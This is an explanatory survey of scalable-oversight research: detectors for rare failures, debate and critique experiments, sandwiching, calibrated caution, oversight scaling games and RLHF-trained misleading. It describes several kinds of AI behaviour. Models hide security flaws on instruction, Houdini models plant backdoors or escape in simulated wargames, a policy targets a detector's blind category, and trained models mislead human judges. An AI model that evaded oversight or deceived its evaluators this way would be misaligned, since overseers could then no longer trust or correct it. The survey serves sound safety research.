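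UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, builds its safety case for debate on this distinction and gives Christiano's formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. A setting is low-stakes if ρ × k, roughly the damage possible before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect reward signal, continual retraining could keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, to around

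ρ × k × √T.

The average loss per decision therefore halves each time the number of decisions quadruples. Christiano can't prove this for neural networks but expects something similar to hold.

UK AISI applies the idea to an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, after which its developers reset everything. The safety case is that debate keeps the share of bad actions below some limit, and that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the limit allows. It doesn't require every action to be good.

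Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions, the chance of reaching 30 is less than one in a million. If it takes only one, sabotage is almost certainly possible. A scheming agent wouldn't choose its bad actions independently, so UK AISI assumes that each bad action does as much harm as it can. The developers also have to keep the sessions separate, or bad actions could add up across them.

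UK AISI acknowledges that this argument fails in high-stakes settings. Developers there can't wait for mistakes and then retrain, so they need evidence in advance that the system won't behave worse in use than in training. One suggestion is to judge candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could make that world steadily worse if nobody understood the steps. Retraining corrects mistakes that people eventually notice, so occasional misses are acceptable in low-stakes oversight, but the grades still need to be right on average.

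### How rare failures defeat a good detector

Suppose one output in 10,000 is disastrous, and a detector catches 99% of the disastrous outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million outputs, the results would be:

| | Disastrous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Passed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 100 of the outputs this detector flags is a real failure. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the detector, because it classifies about 99% of outputs correctly, while a detector that passed everything would classify about 99.99% correctly.

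If a person took ten minutes to check each flag, the work would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year for one full-time reviewer. After a hundred false alarms in a row, the reviewer might also stop looking carefully. Developers could instead discard everything the detector flags. They would lose only 1% of the harmless outputs, which matters little if the policy can easily generate replacements.

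Missed disasters are harder to deal with. Cutting 100 bad outputs to one is an excellent result in a low-stakes setting, but when the stakes are high, the remaining one may be enough to cause a disaster. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each of 100 disastrous outputs, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.99% chance of catching each one.

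It is also hard to tell whether a detector is that good. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of disasters, researchers would have to test it on about 300 disasters and see it catch every one. If one output in 10,000 is a disaster, finding 300 means searching about three million outputs from ordinary use, and someone has to recognise the disasters among them.

Small tests can make a model look much safer than it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they answered once. Over 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Models that seem equally safe on a single answer can therefore differ in their rare failures.

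Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate how often such failures occur. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change by giving each harmful answer the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe version, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty appearances in 500 samples then give an estimate of 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

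*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but devotes more sampling to partly written answers that seem likely to turn harmful. Both methods still need a judge that recognises harm. They reduce the computation needed to count known kinds of failure, but they can't count failures that the judge would pass.

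### Whether catching is the easier job

Catching only the worst failures has one clear advantage over grading: an evaluator can reject an output after confirming a single decisive flaw, but may need to know all the flaws to grade it fairly. Suppose a plan has five fatal flaws and an assistant has an independent 50% chance of finding each. The assistant has a 97% chance of finding at least one, but only a 3% chance of finding all five.

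The discriminator–critique gap may matter less when evaluators only need to catch the worst failures. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike says an AI system that does safety research doesn't have to report every flaw it knows of in a proposal, as long as people have some other way to find the rest. Evaluators also don't have to settle close calls between two decent answers, where people often disagree. Debate experiments provide some support, since debate has helped judges reject wrong answers.

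People may also be less likely to overlook more serious errors, so that the ones they miss would be minor. UK AISI thinks this is plausible. It is reasonable for ordinary accidents, since a missing support in a bridge design is easier to notice than some wasted steel. But UK AISI only hopes that it holds for AI systems and gives no evidence that it does.

The advantage shrinks when an output has only one fatal flaw. The assistant with a 50% chance of finding each flaw would then miss the fatal one half the time. Approving an output is also harder than rejecting one, just as proving that a program has no bugs is harder than proving that it has one.

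Disasters are harder to catch when a policy is trying to cause harm, or has learned which failures go unpunished, because the detector's weakest category then matters more than its average. UK AISI's main worry is a system that behaves badly exactly where human judgement can't catch it. Suppose disasters come in 100 equally common kinds, and a detector catches every disaster of 99 kinds and none of the last. It catches 99% of accidental disasters, but a policy that always chooses the last kind will get past it every time.

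Catching the worst failures is probably easier than grading overall quality when the failures are accidental and obvious once someone points them out. It may well be harder if a capable policy deliberately fails in ways that are hard to notice.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some methods ask less of evaluators than a full verdict. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that span several specialities, so that no expert can answer them alone. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. The method uses such answers to estimate how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions:

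1. For each question, pick one of the K options at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct.
2. If the specialist says yes, record the correct answer. If the specialist says no, record that this option is wrong.
3. Among the questions with a "no", find the share q in which the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out.

The estimated accuracy from the "no" answers is then

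accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four options and the AI system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The formula corrects for luck, since a wrong answer still avoids the ruled-out option two times in three. If the specialists are right and the ruled-out option is chosen at random from the wrong ones, the estimate is correct on average.

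A "no" carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more of them. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A "no" answers, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is about four with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

On medical exam questions, estimates of GPT-5 nano's accuracy from samples of 300 "no" answers averaged 92.67%, compared with 92.66% on the full answer key. The match was partly luck, since a single estimate had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, the standard deviation was about 16 points. Combining the "no" answers with some ordinary labels gave steadier estimates. Yin and colleagues also used the "no" answers to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents it found beat hand-designed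 ones on three benchmarks.

Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers in these experiments from answer keys instead of collecting them from specialists, so the results support the mathematics but don't show how reliably specialists can rule options out. The method also works only for questions with a fixed list of options.

The method measures average quality and isn't designed to catch individual failures, even though each expert only rejects answers. With four options, an expert who rules out one wrong option at random exposes only a third of the system's wrong answers. A hospital that wanted to catch dangerous diagnoses would do better to ask the specialist in whichever field the system had named.

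### Adjusting caution to the results

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, aim to keep the rate of harmful actions below a chosen target, even if no overseer fully understands the agent. Their method requires a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or making a minimal change, and works as follows:

1. The agent proposes several actions, including the fallback, and gives each a score U for how useful it is.
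2. Several weaker overseers also score each action. The penalty Δ is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for the fallback.
3. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λ × Δ, where λ is the current level of caution.
4. After learning whether the action did harm, it updates λ to λ + η × (harm − α). Here harm is between 0 and 1, α is the target rate and η sets the size of the adjustment.

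With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful action, which is how the rate settles near one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average harm is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ* is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. The last term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of situations.

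The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The shortest solution was the fallback. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution after seeing only four random files from the project.

| Target for harmful solutions | Harmful solutions chosen | Solutions that passed the tests |
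|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker models kept the rate of harm close to each target, but at the 5% target the system solved only half as many problems as it did without oversight, and only slightly more than it would have by always using the fallback. (The 29% includes solutions that passed the tests but contained a planted flaw.) Caution reduced performance much less in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a 15% target, the agent scored about as well as an unrestricted one, while its rate of violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%.

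The guarantee depends on finding out which actions did harm. The researchers knew because they had planted the flaws, but in real use someone has to discover them. Delays in discovery only slow the method down, but consistent oversights can push the true rate of harm above the target. If people never notice harm in 3% of cases, a target of 5% could allow a true rate of 8%. The proof also assumes that the overseers score every action at least slightly differently from the fallback. If they score a harmful action the same as the fallback, its penalty is zero, and making the method more cautious won't block it.

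Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes less cautious after every harmless action, so after a long safe period it can allow the action that causes the disaster. Even if it started fully cautious with a target of one disaster in 10,000 actions, the guarantee would allow two in the first 10,000. The method can control failures that people can observe and survive, but in a high-stakes setting the first correction would come too late.

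## How accuracy changes as the capability gap widens

To show that assisted evaluation keeps pace, researchers have to repeat the same test with increasingly capable models. Few have done this, and most experiments cover a single capability gap.

### What a good test needs

A good test of whether evaluation keeps pace has four features:

1. The researchers know the right verdicts, either from an answer key or from experts who take no part in the evaluation.
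2. The capability gap takes several sizes. A result may depend on how strong the judge is as well as on how far ahead the policy is. Wang, who studies how policies learn to exploit judges, points out that only pairs with similar gaps and different judges can separate the two.
3. The researchers compare assisted evaluators with someone who simply trusts the model.
4. Neither side of the comparison has an artificial advantage. Evaluators shouldn't learn the right answer after each question, for instance, because nobody could tell them in real use. Consultancy has the opposite problem, since an AI that has to argue for a wrong answer half the time is an unusually bad one to trust.

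The comparison with simple trust matters because a stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, so even someone who accepts everything becomes more accurate. Suppose an evaluator rejects half of a policy's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones:

| Policy's answers that are right | Correct verdicts from accepting everything | Correct verdicts from this evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 90.5% |
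| 99% | 99% | 94.6% |

The evaluator is equally skilled in every row, but in the last row it does worse than accepting every answer would, because so many answers are right that it rejects more right ones than wrong ones. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether oversight is scaling. Researchers need to report separately how often evaluators reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

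Assisted evaluation is keeping pace if, as the policy and its assistant improve, the same people spending about the same time on each answer still reject as large a share of the wrong answers, without rejecting more of the right ones. It is falling behind if that share drops from one model to the next, or holds steady only because people spend far longer on each answer. Once people reject wrong answers no more often than right ones, their verdicts no longer help identify which answers are right.

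### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to study this problem before models surpass everyone. Researchers choose a task where the model's ability is "sandwiched" between that of a less skilled group of people and that of experts. The less skilled group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result at the end.

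In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't code try to train a model to program as well as it would with feedback from expert programmers. In another, people who speak only English or only French try to get a model to translate well between the two. Cotra also wanted researchers to show that the human work wouldn't have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times as long, which a single sandwiching experiment can't show.

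Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early, simplified version of the proposal, which they describe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People could only chat with the model, not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other answered questions from the QuALITY benchmark about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. All the questions had four options.

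| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combining their answers | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than people or the model alone, even though the model was an ordinary chatbot that often made mistakes. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, and to ask for quotations that they could find in the story.

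The conditions were favourable, though. People saw the right answer after each question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. The researchers also left out one person from each of the two groups of five, because these people had scored 84% and 89% without help and so didn't need the model. Leaving them out was reasonable for a sandwiching experiment, but it made cases where the model didn't help harder to see. Even when the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

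### Whether people add anything to the model

People could have done well on MMLU without evaluating the model, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that this may explain some of the improvement. In the transcripts, they found that people sent the model fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and did best when they didn't consult it at all. If the improvement came from questioning the model closely, longer conversations should have gone better. But people probably talked for longer about harder questions, so this is weak evidence.

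A rough calculation makes the explanation more plausible. People alone scored 57.2%, which is what they would get if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. Suppose they gave the answers they knew and accepted the model's for the other 57% of questions, and the model got 57.2% of those right. They would then score about 76%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored.

The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below people's actual score of 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between conversation length and success on QuALITY. People hadn't had time to read the stories, so they could rarely rely on what they already knew. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's claims, although they needed a text to check them against.

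A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest isn't overseeing the model, because they never catch a mistake on a question they couldn't have answered alone. They also add nothing once the model knows everything they know.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few people could answer, about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two options. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it 69%. Others also read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which isn't significantly different from the model alone.

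In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look into, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

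People became more confident in the model's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a reason to believe it. The list of suggestions didn't help much, since experts judged that when the model was wrong, only 39% of the suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

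The experiments used old models and very simple forms of help, and Recchia and colleagues don't take the results as evidence against scalable oversight in general. Overall scores don't show how many mistakes people caught, because people may have caught some while wrongly rejecting correct answers. But the experiments show how easily an evaluator who knows that a model is usually right can end up agreeing with it.

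### Asking people only about doubtful cases

People may add more if they judge only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from AI-written answers. An AI fact-checker correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time. People were right 75.1% of the time when judging alone and 80.6% when several voted on each sentence.

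The AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found, without its conclusions.

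This is one of the few demonstrations that people can improve on an AI system that is better than they are overall. But the improvement comes entirely from the 15% of sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in the high-confidence sentences, which no person reviewed. If a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but is more confident when it makes them, people will have fewer chances to correct it.

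The study also shows that help that works at one capability gap may not work at another. In a later round, people who had practised the task were right 82.7% of the time on their own, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues call the combination of human and AI strengths a "moving target". Here the gap changed because people improved, but developers will also need to test the help again if the AI improves instead.

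### Debates with stronger debaters

Two 2024 studies found that a judge of fixed ability became more accurate as the debaters became more capable, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters that could read a story hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything.

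That is the pattern one would hope for if oversight scales. But the size of the benefit depended heavily on the set-up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of it came from debaters quoting text that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains when nothing was hidden from the judge, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

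Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a wider gap without hiding any text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects in front of non-experts, about half of whom began with a false belief. Participants chose between two statements and were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a significant change.

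Debate can therefore help people judge a model that knows much more than they do. But 57.6% accuracy is only slightly better than chance, and far too low for most training. Having several people vote, and weighting their votes by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges responded differently to the same debates. When the researchers didn't give them a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. In the other settings, AI judges mostly showed no gain comparable to people's. Since most studies of the capability gap use AI judges, their results may not apply to people.

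### Fitting curves to oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. The researchers had many AI models play both roles against one another and rated each model separately in each role.

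The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. As a measure of this they used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability g in three stages:

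- Below some level g₁, the model can't play the game properly, and its rating stays at a minimum E₁.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁), where α is the number of points gained for each extra point of general ability.
- Above g₂, the model plays as well as anyone can, and the rating stays at a maximum E₂.

Researchers tested this with a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who lands on 16 can always win, because the opponent must leave the count between 17 and 20, within reach of 21. Weak models played badly, play improved steadily among stronger models, and models that found the perfect strategy couldn't improve further.

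The four oversight games gave quite different results. The last column shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find one secret enemy by talking and voting | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
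| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, debaters' rating stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot code that contains a hidden malicious function | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimate of the four games, at 51.7%, but that is barely better than no oversight because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates for all four games fall further when the overseen system is even stronger.

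These estimates don't come from games that anyone played across a 400-point gap. Engels and colleagues calculated them from the fitted lines, for a procedure they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the next Guard, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product

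p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Dividing a capability gap into more steps makes each step smaller but adds more chances to fail. Suppose both roles gain one rating point for each point of general ability, and a Guard has an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. The Guard would then have a 50% chance against a Houdini that is 800 points more capable. With two steps of 400 points, the chance of success is 91% at each step and 83% overall. Four equal steps raise the overall chance to 88%, but eight lower it to 87%.

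Nesting doesn't help when the game favours neither side. In such a game, oversight across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Recursive schemes of this kind therefore need a task on which the overseer has a clear advantage at equal ability, which is another reason it matters whether checking is easier than producing. The estimates in the table use the best-performing number of steps for each game.

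### How closely the games resemble evaluation

Only the debate game gives the Guard anything like an assistant. In the other games, a weaker model has to catch a stronger one without critiques from a model of similar strength, so the low success rates mostly measure unassisted oversight. They help show why assistance might be necessary, but not how well it works.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the other games to real work, since it resembles code review. Skill at inserting backdoors rises faster than skill at finding them, but Engels and colleagues found that stronger models were only more likely to write a working backdoor, not better at hiding one. In the games played, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The 10% estimate therefore appears to depend on extrapolating the trends to models beyond those tested.

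Wargames is further from evaluation. Another AI model narrates the story and decides whether the AI system escaped, so the result depends on what that model treats as plausible. The narration also repeats itself, with the AI system trying to manipulate a scientist named Dr Anya Sharma in 12% of the games.

The debate results are more informative. The debaters' rating stays flat because both sides get better together, so stronger debaters don't make the judge less accurate. That is encouraging if the judge is a person whose ability doesn't change. But judging improves only when the judge becomes more capable, which AI judges can do and people mostly can't. These results came from questions about common misconceptions, and two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth set, neither the judges nor the debaters improved much.

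Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they only prompted the models to deceive, whereas training might produce better deceivers. Their nested estimates also assume that the steps are independent, but a model that gets past the first Guard would become the second one and could deliberately let the next model through. A Guard's win in one game doesn't show that the Houdini can be trusted with anything else.

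### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested critiques across several pairs of models on tasks closer to real evaluation. A stronger model attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and another copy of it acted as critic and stated whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. The solutions could be checked against tests or answer keys.

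For comparison, the solver argued for its own solution with no critic present. This setup, called open consultancy, is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because the solver never has to defend an answer other than its own.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which does not reward a judge for accepting everything. For the verdict "wrong", let P be the share of rejected answers that really are wrong, and R the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for the verdict "correct". The table also shows how often each model could solve the problems alone.

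| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

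The two pairs with the widest gaps both gained a lot, so a wide gap doesn't by itself prevent critiques from helping. But those were the only two pairs that did the puzzles, so the type of task may explain their gains. The first two pairs did the same task with almost the same gap (8.5 and 8.7 points), but only one of them gained. So how much better the stronger model is at solving problems doesn't predict whether its critiques will help.

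Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that do separate the pairs that gained from those that didn't. One is that the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that didn't gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the critiques added nothing to the judge's own assessment. Every stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose critiques didn't help, so that advantage isn't enough if the judge is just as good at checking.

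The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. Among correct verdicts, the researchers recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairs that gained, judges did so in at least 91% of cases when a critic was present. With gpt-oss, the figure fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and with the smallest Qwen judge from 61–67% to 25–53%. These judges mostly summarised what each side had said. People may do the same if critiques become too long or technical to check.

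When debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, without judges rejecting many more correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as those who also saw the rebuttals. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain.

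The two conditions are a hypothesis that fits the data from five pairs, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. If the conditions hold more widely, the first should become easier to meet as assistants pull further ahead of people. The second should become harder to meet, because people will understand less of what the assistants tell them. Developers could measure both before relying on a critic, but only on problems with known answers.

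### Relying less on the judge

If judges can't follow a dispute between stronger models, those models could try to settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two models that disagree look for the exact source of the disagreement, and each can change its position. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

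Jiang and colleagues prove that when the two models usually reach agreement, the result depends mostly on them and hardly at all on the judge. Accuracy could then rise with the models' ability, however weak the judge is. But the judge would mostly be trusting the models, and would accept a wrong answer if both settled on it. The method also assumes the models sincerely try to find the truth, which is part of what oversight is supposed to check.

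Another approach simplifies the judge's job to extracting basic facts from a record, and a logic program then checks whether they are consistent. *FormalJudge* (2026) tests this method on records of AI agents that may have deceived someone. Ordinary AI judges became much less accurate as the agents grew from small models to large ones, even when the judges reasoned step by step, because the large agents' stories were more coherent. The new method's accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size, including when a model with 7 billion parameters judged one with 72 billion.

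This is the clearest case of one method that stops improving while another keeps pace on the same task. But the second method, like a proof checker, works only where someone can turn the question into facts and rules.

### When models overtake the experts

Tests of the capability gap depend on someone knowing the right answers, which is becoming harder to arrange. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets of long solutions, some of them flawed, to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and marked where the flaws were or described them. Researchers can therefore test whether an evaluator found the real flaw or rejected a bad solution for the wrong reason.

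Accuracy may decline on harder problems because judges find the arguments more difficult, or because debaters have started to win with bad arguments. Training would reward dishonesty only in the second case, and a record of right and wrong verdicts isn't enough to show which is happening.

The table shows how often the best AI model and the human experts identified the actual flaw, for the datasets with a human comparison.

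| Kind of work | Best AI model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on code for faulty reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| Legal reasoning | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Reasoning about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Lojban translation | 86.6% | 86.7% |

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, matched or beat the experts in nearly every comparison. Some of the human scores are probably too low. The medical score, for example, comes from a single clinician, while several clinicians together established the correct answers. Both people and models did worst on arguments that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. An evaluator who checks only the conclusion would accept these arguments.

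Some models also showed something like the discriminator–critique gap. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o could tell flawed solutions from sound ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 could, but it was worse at finding the errors.

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and in these fields there may soon be none. Researchers can still have a weak AI model judge a stronger one on questions whose answers experts have already checked. They can then make the capability gap as wide as they like, but they have to assume that people would respond to the assistant as the weak model does, and people in Carro and colleagues' debates often responded differently.

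## Whether oversight holds while the policy is trained against it

Most studies of the capability gap test evaluators on answers that were not optimised to get favourable verdicts from them. An evaluator that does well on such answers can still fail once a policy is trained on its verdicts.

### How training finds a judge's weak point

This can happen even if the judge never changes. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, 39% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but unusually persuasive. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones and all of the persuasive wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by the rate at which the judge accepts it, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

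| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers the judge accepts | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 59% | 89% |
| 2 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 40 | 47% | 95% | 42% |
| 60 | 10% | 99% | 9% |

Training works very well at first because it removes ordinary mistakes. But persuasive answers have a small advantage over correct ones that compounds each round. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate would think the policy was still improving.

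The outcome depends less on the judge's average accuracy than on whether it accepts any kind of wrong answer more often than right ones. If an assistant's critiques reduced the acceptance of persuasive wrong answers from 100% to 50%, training would eliminate them along with the other wrong answers. Training could succeed even with a judge that rejected most right answers, as long as it rejected every kind of wrong answer more often. Real policies can produce new kinds of answer during training, so nobody can check every kind in advance.

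### People misled by a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training can make a model better at misleading people without its developers intending it. They trained two versions of a small model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One version used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbots' replies.

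The researchers trained a second model to write programs. A pilot study had shown that people checked programs mainly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts.

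| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the models' outputs, but the models were hardly right more often. (The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.) In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The students hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

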